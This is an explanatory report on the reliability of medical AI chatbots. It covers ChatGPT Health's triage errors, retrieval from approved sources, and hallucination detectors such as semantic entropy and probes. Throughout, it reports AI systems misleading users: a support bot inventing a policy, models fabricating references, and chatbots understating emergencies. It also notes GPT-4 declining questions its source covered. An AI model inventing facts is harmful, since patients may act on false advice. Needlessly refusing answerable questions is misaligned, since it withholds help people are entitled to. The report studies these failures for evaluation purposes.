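OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within weeks the company reported about 40 million daily users, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, tested how well the chatbot judges urgency, a task doctors call triage. Their best-known finding is that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52 percent of emergencies.

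In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health on 30 scenarios, each written with and without measurements such as blood tests. They ran each version 16 times, varying the patient's race and gender, obstacles to getting care, and remarks that might sway the answer, such as someone playing down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

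The 52 percent is 33 of 64 replies, all of which concerned either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood of people with diabetes. During peer review, the researchers added four more obvious emergencies.

| Emergency | Replies that underestimated the urgency |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 28 of 32 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 32 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis, torn aorta | 0 of 128 |

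Across all six conditions, the rate is 33 of 192, or 17 percent. One reviewer also objected, in the peer review file published with the study, that 16 nearly identical versions of a case are not 16 separate tests, since most of the variations hardly affected the result.

The asthma replies are still worrying. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite four doses from an inhaler, and in one version the measurements pointed to impending respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health repeatedly noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A patient who follows that advice may spend the night at home while the attack gets worse.

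ChatGPT Health also recommended unnecessary doctor's visits. It did so in 65 percent of replies about problems that patients could safely monitor at home, and in 95 percent when the description contained no measurements. A needless visit does far less harm than a missed emergency, but needless visits may be much more common, and guardrails that make a chatbot more cautious can lead to more of them.

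OpenAI told Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, provide some support for that objection. They gave the original 60 case descriptions to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied the wording and the form of the answer. On the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, the models underestimated the urgency in:

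- 17 percent of replies to the original prompt, which demanded a letter.
- 50 percent of replies when the case was in a patient's words and the models answered freely.
- 21 percent of replies when the case was in the same patient's words but the models had to choose a letter.

In every free-text reply counted as a miss, the model recommended same-day care. For ketoacidosis cases without measurements, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the values were high or the patient could not check them. The two language models that graded the replies classed this as "within 24 to 48 hours" because they had to ignore conditional advice. A doctor who reviewed a sample considered such advice appropriate and safe.

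Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, and each format produced new replies, so part of the difference may come from the advice rather than the grading. Still, their results are a good reason not to quote 52 percent as the share of emergencies that chatbots miss. The asthma case without measurements remained difficult in every format, although the reviewing doctor doubted that immediate emergency care was the only defensible answer.

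### Unreliable alerts for people in crisis

ChatGPT Health is supposed to show an alert with a US crisis line number when a user may be at risk of suicide. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with seven scenarios, and the alert appeared in only 41 of 224 replies. In one scenario, a person had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method. The alert appeared all 16 times when the message included no laboratory results or vital signs, but never when the researchers added them.

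The alert appeared in 16 of 96 replies (17 percent) in the three highest-risk scenarios, and in 25 of 128 (20 percent) in the other four. These counts do not quite support one senior author's description of the alerts, in Mount Sinai's announcement of the study, as "inverted relative to clinical risk". In their response to the reviewers, the researchers call the alerts "unpredictably inconsistent", which fits the data better.

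The written advice seems to have been more reliable than the alerts. In psychiatric cases with a single correct level of urgency, ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in only 1 of 64 replies. But a person in crisis may not read to the end of a long answer, and an operator that relies on the alert to reach such people cannot predict when it will appear.

### Why medical test scores are hard to compare

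Models have scored highly on medical exams for years. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which presents an automated test for harmful medical answers, cites a score of 86.5 percent for Google's Med-PaLM 2 on MedQA, a set of exam questions. It also cites an evaluation in which doctors judged 5 to 13 percent of chatbots' replies to real patients' questions unsafe. In a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic", according to *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026).

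These rates measure different things, and neither is a hallucination rate. A reply can be unsafe without containing a false statement. Some errors may also be harmless, and Fan and colleagues did not assess how many of the errors they found in medical answers could hurt a patient. An operator therefore needs to test for harm as well as hallucinations.

Grading harm automatically is also difficult. *No-Harm-Jury* uses a panel of language models, which produced 35 scores for each of 2,849 replies. It cites earlier work in which such judges' agreement on absolute scores was only 0.042, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Wu and colleagues had more success by giving their grader a fixed list of actions for each case. Its agreement with doctors was 0.80, about the same as the doctors' agreement with one another (0.78). It is probably easier to decide whether a reply mentions a blood test than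 to judge how harmful the whole reply is.

Chatbots show signs of progress beyond exams. In a single trial by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, telling GPT-5.3 Instant to reason like a frontline clinician raised its accuracy on the 60 triage cases to 90.0 percent, from 74.2 percent when it answered the same patient-style messages freely. Bean and colleagues doubt that better scores will automatically help real users, and their results with simulated patients support that doubt.

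### Compared with what?

A chatbot that sometimes gives harmful advice may still be better than what people would otherwise use. Wu and colleagues calculated what would happen if the doctor did nothing in each of their cases. They found potential for severe harm in 37 percent of the cases, more than for any model they tested. They point out that specialists are scarce in many places and that waiting for one can do harm. However, the comparison somewhat favors the models, because a doctor who cannot reach a specialist would rarely do nothing.

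For a more realistic comparison, they ran a randomised experiment in which 101 generalist doctors each wrote plans for six cases, two with conventional resources such as web search, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. The doctors did better with access to AI. But those who used the GPT-5.4 assistant sent it only 1.8 messages per case on average and often left out its good recommendations. Their plans still scored below those of many AI systems working alone, which suggests that even trained users do not get the full benefit of a model.

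The evidence is less favourable for the public. In the Oxford experiment, the control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. The chatbots of 2024 therefore brought no measurable benefit on these tasks to people who can search the web. Neither experiment tested people without access to a doctor, for whom the case for chatbots is strongest in principle.

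Whether the hypothetical medicines chatbot reduces or increases harm depends on what people would do without it. It causes £12,000 of harm per 1,000 questions. Suppose that without it, people would guess, get 5 percent of the answers wrong and act on four fifths of those errors. At the same £1,000 per error acted on, guessing would cause £40,000 of harm, so the chatbot prevents £28,000 of harm. If the same people could ask a pharmacist who makes two mistakes per 1,000 questions, and they acted on both, the harm would be only £2,000. Using the chatbot instead of the pharmacist would then add £10,000 of harm.

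Chatbots can also help with tasks in which errors do less harm. Lin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, lists explaining medical jargon, summarising test results and preparing questions for an appointment. A patient preparing for an appointment will soon see a doctor, who can correct a misunderstanding before the patient acts on it. Someone having an asthma attack who asks a chatbot whether to go to hospital may act on the answer before any doctor can correct it.

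## How much does it help to answer from approved sources?

Chatbots usually make fewer false statements when they answer from approved documents instead of from memory, but they also answer fewer questions. In a Japanese test on cancer, chatbots without documents gave false or unsupported answers to about 40 percent of questions. Chatbots restricted to a reviewed cancer website did so for at most 3 percent, but declined to answer more than half. Other tests found smaller gains, and some found that documents made the answers worse.

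### How retrieval works

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2024) compares retrieval-augmented generation to an open-book setting, because the model can consult the retrieved documents instead of relying on imprecise memory.

Suppose a hospital gives its chatbot 300 patient leaflets, and a patient asks, "Can I have coffee before my fasting blood test?" Staff have already chosen the leaflets, and software has cut them into passages. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* used 14 textbooks and 109 guidelines and consensus documents, cut into passages of up to 500 word fragments, with neighbouring passages overlapping by 20 percent. The overlap makes it less likely that a cut will separate an instruction from its exception. With these settings, a leaflet of 1,300 fragments becomes three passages.

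An embedding model, a program trained to represent meaning as numbers, then turns each passage into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the patient's question arrives, the software converts it in the same way and compares it with every stored passage. A common measure, which *Design and Evaluation of a Source-Grounded Medical LLM for Clinical Decision Support* also uses, is cosine similarity:

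similarity = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| × |*p*|)

*q* is the question's vector and *p* is the passage's. To get *q* · *p*, the software multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. |*q*| and |*p*| are the vectors' lengths, and the formula equals 1 when both vectors point in the same direction. Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses three, with (2, 1, 2) as the question's vector.

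| Passage | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| After the blood test, patients can have coffee and a snack | (3, 2, 6) | 20 / (3 × 7) = 0.95 |
| For ten hours before a fasting test, patients may drink only water | (2, 2, 1) | 8 / (3 × 3) = 0.89 |
| Where to park for a blood test | (2, −2, 1) | 4 / (3 × 3) = 0.44 |

The passage about coffee after the test ranks first, although the patient needs the one about water. If the software passes only the top passage to the model, the model may answer that coffee is fine. Passing the top two also gives it the correct rule. Including more passages makes it more likely that the right one is among them, but also adds more irrelevant text.

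The software inserts the chosen passages into the prompt, usually with an instruction to rely on them. In the Japanese test, the instruction told the model to say when it did not know and included the words "don't try to make up an answer". The hospital's chatbot should now reply that the patient may drink only water for ten hours before the test, and link to the leaflet.

Some systems first check whether a question needs a search, and some have the model reword the question before the search. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on the best way to build these systems.

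### Where retrieval fails

Retrieval cannot help if the approved sources do not contain the answer. The chatbot should then decline to answer. Cursor's support system apparently had no information on the login fault, but it invented a policy instead of declining.

The search can also fetch the wrong passages. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts check every step of a typical system on 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of US medical exams. The researchers used expert answers to list 1,924 facts that adequate replies would need. Only 21.8 percent of the top 16 passages retrieved for each question contained any of the facts it needed, and for 31 percent of questions none of the 16 did. Results were somewhat better for patients' questions than for exam questions, but a quarter of patients' questions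 still got no useful passage.

A search can return passages that share a question's wording but don't help answer it. When someone asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, included some of that material in its reply.

A passage can be on the right subject but out of date. In an example from Magesh and colleagues, a legal research tool applied a standard for abortion laws that the US Supreme Court abandoned in 2022. A hospital has the same problem if last year's fasting leaflet is still in the collection, because cosine similarity does not measure which version is current.

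A model may misread even a relevant passage. GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that used 400 mg but did not examine which dose was safe. A patient who opened the link would find the same drug and dose there. Fan and colleagues found a similar weakness with web search, which reduced wrong references more than it reduced unsupported claims.

Models also add material from outside the sources they are given. In the test by Kim and colleagues, 11 percent of GPT-4o's references and 35 percent of Llama's did not come from the passages they had received. When the researchers checked a sample of these extra references by hand, they could not verify the existence of 13 percent of GPT-4o's and 77 percent of Llama's. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) also reports that models often override the evidence they receive.

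Retrieval can even make a model leave out facts it knows. When the search missed a necessary fact, Llama included that fact 39.4 percent of the time, compared with 46.7 percent when it answered the same questions without documents. The model seems to treat the retrieved documents as a guide to what belongs in the answer. This is worrying in health, where most of the severe errors Wu and colleagues found were omissions.

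### A reviewed cancer website compared with Google

Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, compared three kinds of chatbot for answering cancer questions. One used only the website of Japan's National Cancer Center, which medical professionals write and review, another used Google results, and the third had no documents. The researchers built each kind with GPT-4 and with GPT-3.5, then asked all six chatbots the same 62 questions in Japanese. The website covered half of the questions, and the other half came from topics people had raised on a public question-and-answer site.

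The researchers counted invented names, incorrect information and potentially harmful claims without evidence as hallucinations. One question asked which hospital in part of Sapporo could treat bile duct cancer. The chatbots without documents gave a list that included a nonexistent hospital. The GPT-3.5 chatbot with the cancer website declined to name a hospital but suggested contacting a cancer support centre, which was probably the most useful reply.

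| Source and model | Questions answered (of 62) | Answers with hallucinations | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer website, GPT-4 | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| Cancer website, GPT-3.5 | 30 | 2 | 7% |
| Google, GPT-4 | 30 | 8 | 27% |
| Google, GPT-3.5 | 50 | 14 | 28% |
| No documents, GPT-4 | 62 | 23 | 37% |
| No documents, GPT-3.5 | 62 | 25 | 40% |

The chatbots that used the cancer website did better partly because they declined more questions, but the answers they did give were also much more reliable. Both declined all 31 questions that the website did not cover, as they should have. However, the GPT-4 version also declined nine of the 31 questions that the website did cover, while the GPT-3.5 version declined only one. Nishisako and colleagues suspect faults in the search or the database, but the GPT-3.5 version used the same database, so GPT-4 may simply have been too cautious.

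Google helped least on questions where reliable information was probably scarcest. On the 31 questions that the cancer website did not cover, 6 of the 16 answers from GPT-4 with Google contained hallucinations (38 percent), as did 11 of the 22 from GPT-3.5 with Google (50 percent). The same models did no worse without documents, at 35 and 32 percent. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not check the web pages behind the answers. They note that the results included treatments that Japanese regulators had not approved.

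The design somewhat favours the cancer website, because half of the questions came from its own content. One author classified the replies and consulted a colleague only about unclear cases. The models are obsolete, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current chatbots.

Declining more questions does not always make the remaining answers more accurate. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compares three commercial retrieval systems on general questions. CustomGPT.ai declined 11.1 percent, OpenAI's system 3.3 percent and Google's Gemini 0.2 percent, but all three were right 97 to 98 percent of the time when they answered. That works out to about 30 wrong answers per 1,000 questions for Gemini, 22 for CustomGPT.ai and 19 for OpenAI's system, which declined less than a third as many questions as CustomGPT.ai.

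### "Hallucination-free" legal research

Legal publishers have large, professionally edited collections, so retrieval should work well there. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its research tool Lexis+ AI. In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools on more than 200 legal questions and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source for a claim the source did not support.

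Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17 percent. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42 percent accurately and hallucinated on 33 percent. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on 17 percent, but more than 60 percent of its answers were incomplete, meaning it declined to answer or gave no proper sources. Nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a legal database.

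When asked about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI named a real case that another judge had decided. The citation was "hallucination-free" in that it linked to a real document, but a lawyer who relied on the answer would still have been wrong.

The tools hallucinated for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 percent of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI, and reasoning errors to 28 percent. For Westlaw, the figures were 20 and 61 percent, so a better search would probably have helped Lexis+ AI more. An operator can check whether retrieval or reasoning is at fault by reading the retrieved passages alongside the replies.

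The publishers have since changed their products, and beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the 2024 results with caution. It also reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw tool. One brief is not enough to estimate the error rate, but it shows that lawyers still need to check the sources.

### Stronger models gain less

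Kim and colleagues also compared replies with and without retrieved documents. Experts judged 68.0 percent of GPT-4o's replies factual without the documents and 62.0 percent with them. Retrieval did not appear to improve accuracy, though the difference was only 12 replies out of 200 and the experts agreed only moderately on what was factual.

The researchers then tried two remedies. The model first wrote its reasoning about the question, and the software used that reasoning to search. A filter trained on the experts' judgements then removed irrelevant passages. The table shows how accuracy changed on 1,278 published clinical cases, compared with the same model without documents.

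| Model | Standard retrieval (points) | With both remedies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

The remedies helped every model, but GPT-5.4 still did slightly better without documents. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models already contain most of the information in medical textbooks, so the passages add little, and irrelevant ones can mislead. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) also reports that several models' scores fell slightly when they received passages from medical textbooks.

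These tests mostly concern public medical knowledge. Even a very capable model cannot learn a hospital's own fasting rules from a textbook, and its training data may not include a guideline published last month, so the hospital has good reason to use retrieval for the coffee question. For general medical questions, the hospital should first test whether the same model does better without retrieval.

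Reviews of many studies are more favourable. *RAG-X* (2026) cites an odds ratio of 1.35 in favour of retrieval in medicine. At that ratio, a model that answers 70 percent of questions correctly would answer about 76 percent correctly with retrieval. Basu and Huynh (2026), in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, reviewed 44 studies published between 2019 and April 2025, 18 of them on retrieval. Where the studies gave figures, retrieval reduced factual errors by 30 to 50 percent. A chatbot that gave 20 false answers per 1,000 questions would still give 10 to 14.

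That range is a rough guide at best. Basu and Huynh rated 11 studies as high quality, 26 as moderate and 7 as low. Many used small sets of questions or had no clinical validation, and most described their results without standardised measurements. The studies differed too much for the reviewers to combine their results statistically. Seven of the 44 were themselves reviews, so the same experiment may count more than once. Basu and Huynh also report the figure for human oversight, 85 to 95 percent, inconsistently, as a reduction in hallucinations in one place and as overall accuracy in another.

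### When the source itself is bad

A chatbot can report a page faithfully and still mislead the patient if the page is wrong. Researchers asked six chatbots questions such as whether stem cells can cure Alzheimer's disease or help with autism. The chatbots gave 5,025 links in response to 540 queries, and 23.4 percent of the links led to businesses that sell treatments, according to Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026). The share was 53 percent for Meta's Llama, 28 percent for Gemini, 24 percent for ChatGPT, 8 percent for DeepSeek, 4 percent for Claude and 0.8 percent for Grok.

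The researchers found that many of the stem-cell businesses made unsupported claims about these conditions. If a chatbot repeats such a claim and links to the clinic's page, a program that compares the reply with the page will find that they agree. The reply is well grounded, but the patient may still pay for a treatment that does not work.

Businesses can also write pages to attract searches. Of the links to for-profit providers, 17.3 percent led to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autism that none of the questions had mentioned. The researchers believe these clinics published pages about stem cells only to appear in search results.

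A reply can cite a clinic's page while warning against the treatment, so the 23.4 percent is not the share of misleading replies. The differences between chatbots are still large enough to suggest that developers can strongly influence which sources appear.

### Closed collection or open web?

An operator can avoid such pages by limiting the chatbot to documents that staff have reviewed. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, tested the drawbacks of this approach. They studied an Icelandic public service that answers questions about the European Union, before a referendum on resuming membership talks. A Gemini model answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 reviewed articles and once from the open web. Five social science students then assessed 449 of the answers.

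The students judged that 91.5 percent of the web answers addressed the question, compared with 48.5 percent of those from the closed collection. Most of the failures with the closed collection were replies saying that it lacked the information. Its articles dated from 2011 to 2013, so a well-maintained collection would probably do better. The students considered 87 percent of the answers from the closed collection publishable with minor edits, excluding replies that gave no answer, compared with 72 percent for the web, although the two figures cover different sets of questions.

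The students flagged at least one source in 35 percent of the web answers, usually as untrustworthy. The figure for the closed collection was 6 percent, but the two figures are not comparable because the students could flag its articles only as outdated. Web answers with a flagged source addressed the question about as often as the others, and the students found no significant difference in how well they read. A patient would therefore have little chance of noticing a weak source from the answer alone.

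When Einarsson and colleagues listed trusted websites in the system prompt and asked the model to prefer them, the share of citations to those sites rose only from 12 to 21 percent. Search software that discards results from all other sites would be a stricter control, but they did not test this.

| | Closed, reviewed collection | Open web search |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Limited to what staff have added | Something on almost any question |
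| Freshness | Depends on staff replacing old documents | Finds new pages, but also old ones |
| Control | Staff approve every document | Anyone can publish a page that the chatbot may use |

A hospital can fix gaps in a closed collection more easily than it can fix unreliable pages on the web. Staff can record the questions that the chatbot declines and write leaflets on the common ones. They also need to remove old leaflets when the rules change, or the chatbot will keep giving patients last year's fasting instructions with a link to an approved source.

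## Can false statements be caught before the user reads them?

Software can catch many false statements before a chatbot's reply reaches the user, but every method tested so far misses some and also flags true statements. Some methods look for signs that the model is guessing, by asking it the same question several times or by reading its internal activity. Others compare each claim with a trusted source and rewrite any that don't match. Developers can also train a model to say "I don't know". Most of these checks need the finished reply, so the user has to wait while they run.

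### Asking the same question ten times

Suppose a patient asks a clinic's chatbot how long to fast before a blood test. Before showing a reply, the software can have the model answer ten times, with the usual randomness in its word choice. If the model learned the answer in training, all ten replies should mean the same thing, but if it is guessing, they will probably differ, as DeepSeek-V3's three dates for Kalai's birthday did.

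Simply comparing the texts would not work, because "ten hours" and "don't eat for ten hours" are different texts with the same meaning. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford proposed a solution in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their method puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, which a language model or a smaller specialised program decides. It then calculates the semantic entropy:

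*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

In the simplest version, *p* is the share of answers in each group, and the sum runs over all groups. The table uses the natural logarithm.

| Ten answers about fasting | Calculation | *H* |
|---|---|---|
| All say ten hours | −1 × ln 1 | 0 |
| Five say ten hours, three say eight, two say twelve | 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 | 1.03 |
| All ten differ | ln 10 | 2.30 |

The software flags the answer if *H* is above the operator's chosen threshold. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning.

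The method can group answers incorrectly. In one case it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and flagged a correct reply. Long replies also take more work, because the software has to split them into claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and collect several new answers to every question.

### Errors the model repeats every time

If the model wrongly says "eight hours" all ten times, *H* is 0, as it would be if the model gave the correct answer all ten times. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not help with such errors, which a model may have learned from false statements in its training text.

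Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, collected 15 more answers to each, and called the error self-consistent if all the answers meant the same. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. A score below 0.5, which is worse than chance, is possible because correct answers sometimes vary a little, and this makes them look more suspicious than an error the model always repeats.

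Larger models made far fewer errors that varied across repeated answers, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. Semantic entropy may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) adds that models trained to follow instructions may give similar answers even when they are uncertain.

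False statements that follow other false statements are harder to detect. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) examined long replies from four small models and compared the first false claim in a run of false claims with those directly after it. The later claims were nearly four times as numerous, and their semantic entropy was 28 to 34 percent lower. A chatbot that has invented a Saturday clinic might then give the same invented closing time in every sample, because that time fits what it has already written.

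Recent results are well below those of 2024. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. On question answering, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.66, depending on the model. Asking the model to state its confidence worked better for three of the four main models. Newer models may explain the drop, but so may the different questions and the use of five samples per question instead of ten. The best detectors that use the model's internal activity reached 0.78 to 0.82 on the same questions, but no detector exceeded 0.70 on summaries.

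### Reading internal activity

While a model writes, it represents each word fragment as a long list of numbers. A small program called a probe can learn which patterns in these numbers tend to accompany false statements. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise invented names, dates, citations and similar details in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label such details in long answers from several open models. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. It needs almost no extra computation and gives this probability while the model is still writing.

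On HealthBench, a set of medical questions not used in training, the probes had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 for semantic entropy. The best probes caught about 70 percent of invented details and wrongly flagged 10 percent of genuine ones. Suppose a clinic's chatbot gives 1,000 details and 50 are invented. At these rates, a probe would flag 35 invented details and 95 genuine ones, so almost three quarters of the details it flagged would be genuine.

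The labels contained errors. When the researchers planted 904 errors in passages from Wikipedia, the labelling procedure found 81 percent of them and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the unchanged details. The probes also target invented details, so they could easily miss a false statement made up entirely of real ones. Aesthetify's chatbot made such a statement when it attributed a genuine medical title to a real doctor who did not hold it.

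Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model whenever the probe's score got too high and replying "I don't know." The remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider this impractical.

A hospital that rents a closed model cannot inspect the model's internal activity. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) instead run the retrieved passages, the question and the finished reply through a second, open model. A probe then uses the second model's activity to estimate whether the passages support the reply. The researchers trained the probe on 15,090 replies that people had checked. On 2,700 others, it had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89 and took 60 to 198 milliseconds per reply. According to *PARALLAX* (2026), detectors that need extra runs of the model do little better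 than chance on the same collection.

A second model may also help with repeated (self-consistent) errors, because different models tend to make different ones. Of the questions on which one model made a self-consistent error, a larger model did the same on only 9.6 percent. When Tan and colleagues added a second model's internal activity to their probe, the probe's AUROC on these errors rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

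Asking the second model directly worked much worse than reading its activity. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked the same four models whether any part of a reply lacked support, the AUROC was between 0.42 and 0.73. They tried only one wording of the question, so a better wording might narrow the gap.

The probe works less well when bad replies are rare. Rathmayr and colleagues report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of bad replies caught and the share of flags that are right. For their largest model, it was 0.76 overall at the default threshold, but fell to about 0.40 for replies from the two text generators that made unsupported statements only about a tenth of the time. A detector would score 0.40 if, for example, it caught 40 percent of the bad replies and 60 percent of its flags were false. A clinic whose chatbot already answers from approved leaflets should expect bad replies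 to be rare, so it would have to choose and test its own threshold. The researchers did not test the probe on medical text, and all the replies came from models released in 2023.

### Checking each claim against a guideline

Claim-level checking splits a reply into single statements and tests each one against evidence. Unlike an uncertainty score, it shows which sentence conflicts with which source. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tested it on four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology (ESC). Their system works in five steps:

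1. GPT-5.4 answers a question in six or seven sentences from memory.
2. GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper model, splits the answer into claims. It sets aside those about the individual patient, which a guideline cannot confirm.
3. A search fetches the five guideline passages most similar to each remaining claim.
4. GPT-4.1-mini decides whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or leave it open.
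5. GPT-5.4 rewrites the contradicted claims, and the new answer goes back to step 2. The system allows up to three rewrites.

The researchers gave GPT-5.4 no documents in the first step so that hallucinations would occur naturally. The system rewrites only claims that the passages contradict, so an invented detail that they neither support nor contradict stays in the answer.

The researchers wrote 160 questions with the help of another model, and a practising internist approved them. Of these, 100 described a patient and 60 asked about facts such as thresholds. The system answered each question three times with each of four versions of the search, which gave 1,920 final answers.

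Many tests of this kind assume that every flagged claim is false. Masimov and colleagues instead examined by hand all 606 claims flagged in the first round, and the internist confirmed which were hallucinations:

| What the flagged claim was | Flags |
|---|---|
| A real hallucination that contradicted the guideline | 284 |
| Consistent with the guideline, so the checker was wrong | 235 |
| Correct according to another source | 50 |
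| Based on a different edition of the guideline | 37 |

Only 47 percent of the flags (284 of 606) marked real hallucinations. A hospital would probably also want to catch advice from an outdated edition, but even if all 37 claims in the last row were outdated, only 53 percent of the flags would have been useful.

Most of the real hallucinations were small deviations. Of 59 distinct errors, 25 concerned a number, such as a threshold or dose, and 14 concerned the strength or logic of a recommendation. Only six cited a part of the guideline for something that part did not contain.

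### What the percentages are shares of

The study's main percentages look contradictory until one sees what each is a share of.

| Result | Share of what | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 45–51% | Flags that were real hallucinations, by version of the search | From 63 of 141 to 78 of 154 |
| 36–41% | Confirmed errors flagged in an average single run | About 21 to 24 of 59 |
| 71–80% | Confirmed errors flagged in at least one of three runs | 42 to 47 of 59 |
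| 35% | Genuine errors still flagged at the end that the rewriting had introduced | 17 of 49 |
| 1.7% | Final answers with a genuine error that was still flagged | 32 of 1,920 |
| 3.2% | Accepted claims that were wrong | Estimated from a blind review of 100 |

The 284 real hallucinations represent 59 distinct errors, because the same error could appear in several runs and searches. With the best version of the search, the checker flagged 47 of the 59: 27 in one run only, 14 in two runs and 6 in all three. An average run therefore flagged about 24 errors, or 41 percent of the 59, calculated as (27 + 2 × 14 + 3 × 6) / 3.

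A single run may be slightly better than that suggests. GPT-5.4 seems to have written a new answer for each run, so some errors may have been absent from an answer rather than missed by the checker. But the 59 include only errors that the checker flagged at least once, so both shares of the 59 look better than they should.

The rewriting removed many errors but also created some. For example, a clinic's chatbot might correctly tell a patient to drink only water before a fasting test. If the search fetches a passage that allows coffee *after* the test, the checker may flag a contradiction and have the model rewrite the sentence to allow coffee. In the cardiology study, rewriting made 15 distinct claims worse after the checker had wrongly flagged them.

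The final answers still contained 76 flagged claims, of which 27 were correct and 49 were errors. The rewriting had introduced 17 of the errors, 26 were original hallucinations that the system had failed to fix, and six had other causes. The errors were spread over 32 answers, which gives the rate of 1.7 percent.

Masimov and colleagues describe the improvement as roughly tenfold, but they compare 284 claims with 32 answers. When both figures count claims, genuine errors fell from 284 to 49, or nearly sixfold. That is still a large improvement for a system that cost less than two US cents per answer.

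The 1.7 percent also leaves out every error the checker accepted. To estimate how many there were, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without knowing the models' verdicts and found five wrong. The sample deliberately included all 11 claims on which a second model had disagreed with the checker. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that 3.2 percent of accepted claims were wrong, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 6.7 percent.

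If 3.2 percent of the 14,274 claims the system accepted were wrong, that would be about 450 wrong claims, or roughly one for every four answers. The range is from one for every 20 answers to one for every two. All five errors in the sample were small, such as a heart-rate threshold given as 175 beats per minute instead of 170. Still, far more than 1.7 percent of the final answers probably contained some kind of error.

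The second model, GPT-5.4, was useful mainly for deciding what a person should check. Three of the 11 accepted claims that it disputed were wrong, compared with two of the other 89. It was less useful for correcting the checker's false alarms, because it agreed with 113 of the 235.

The best version of the search looked only in the guideline section the question was based on. A hospital's software would first have to find the right section, so it might not do as well. The study also relied on one clinician and on models from one company.

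### Training a model to say "I don't know"

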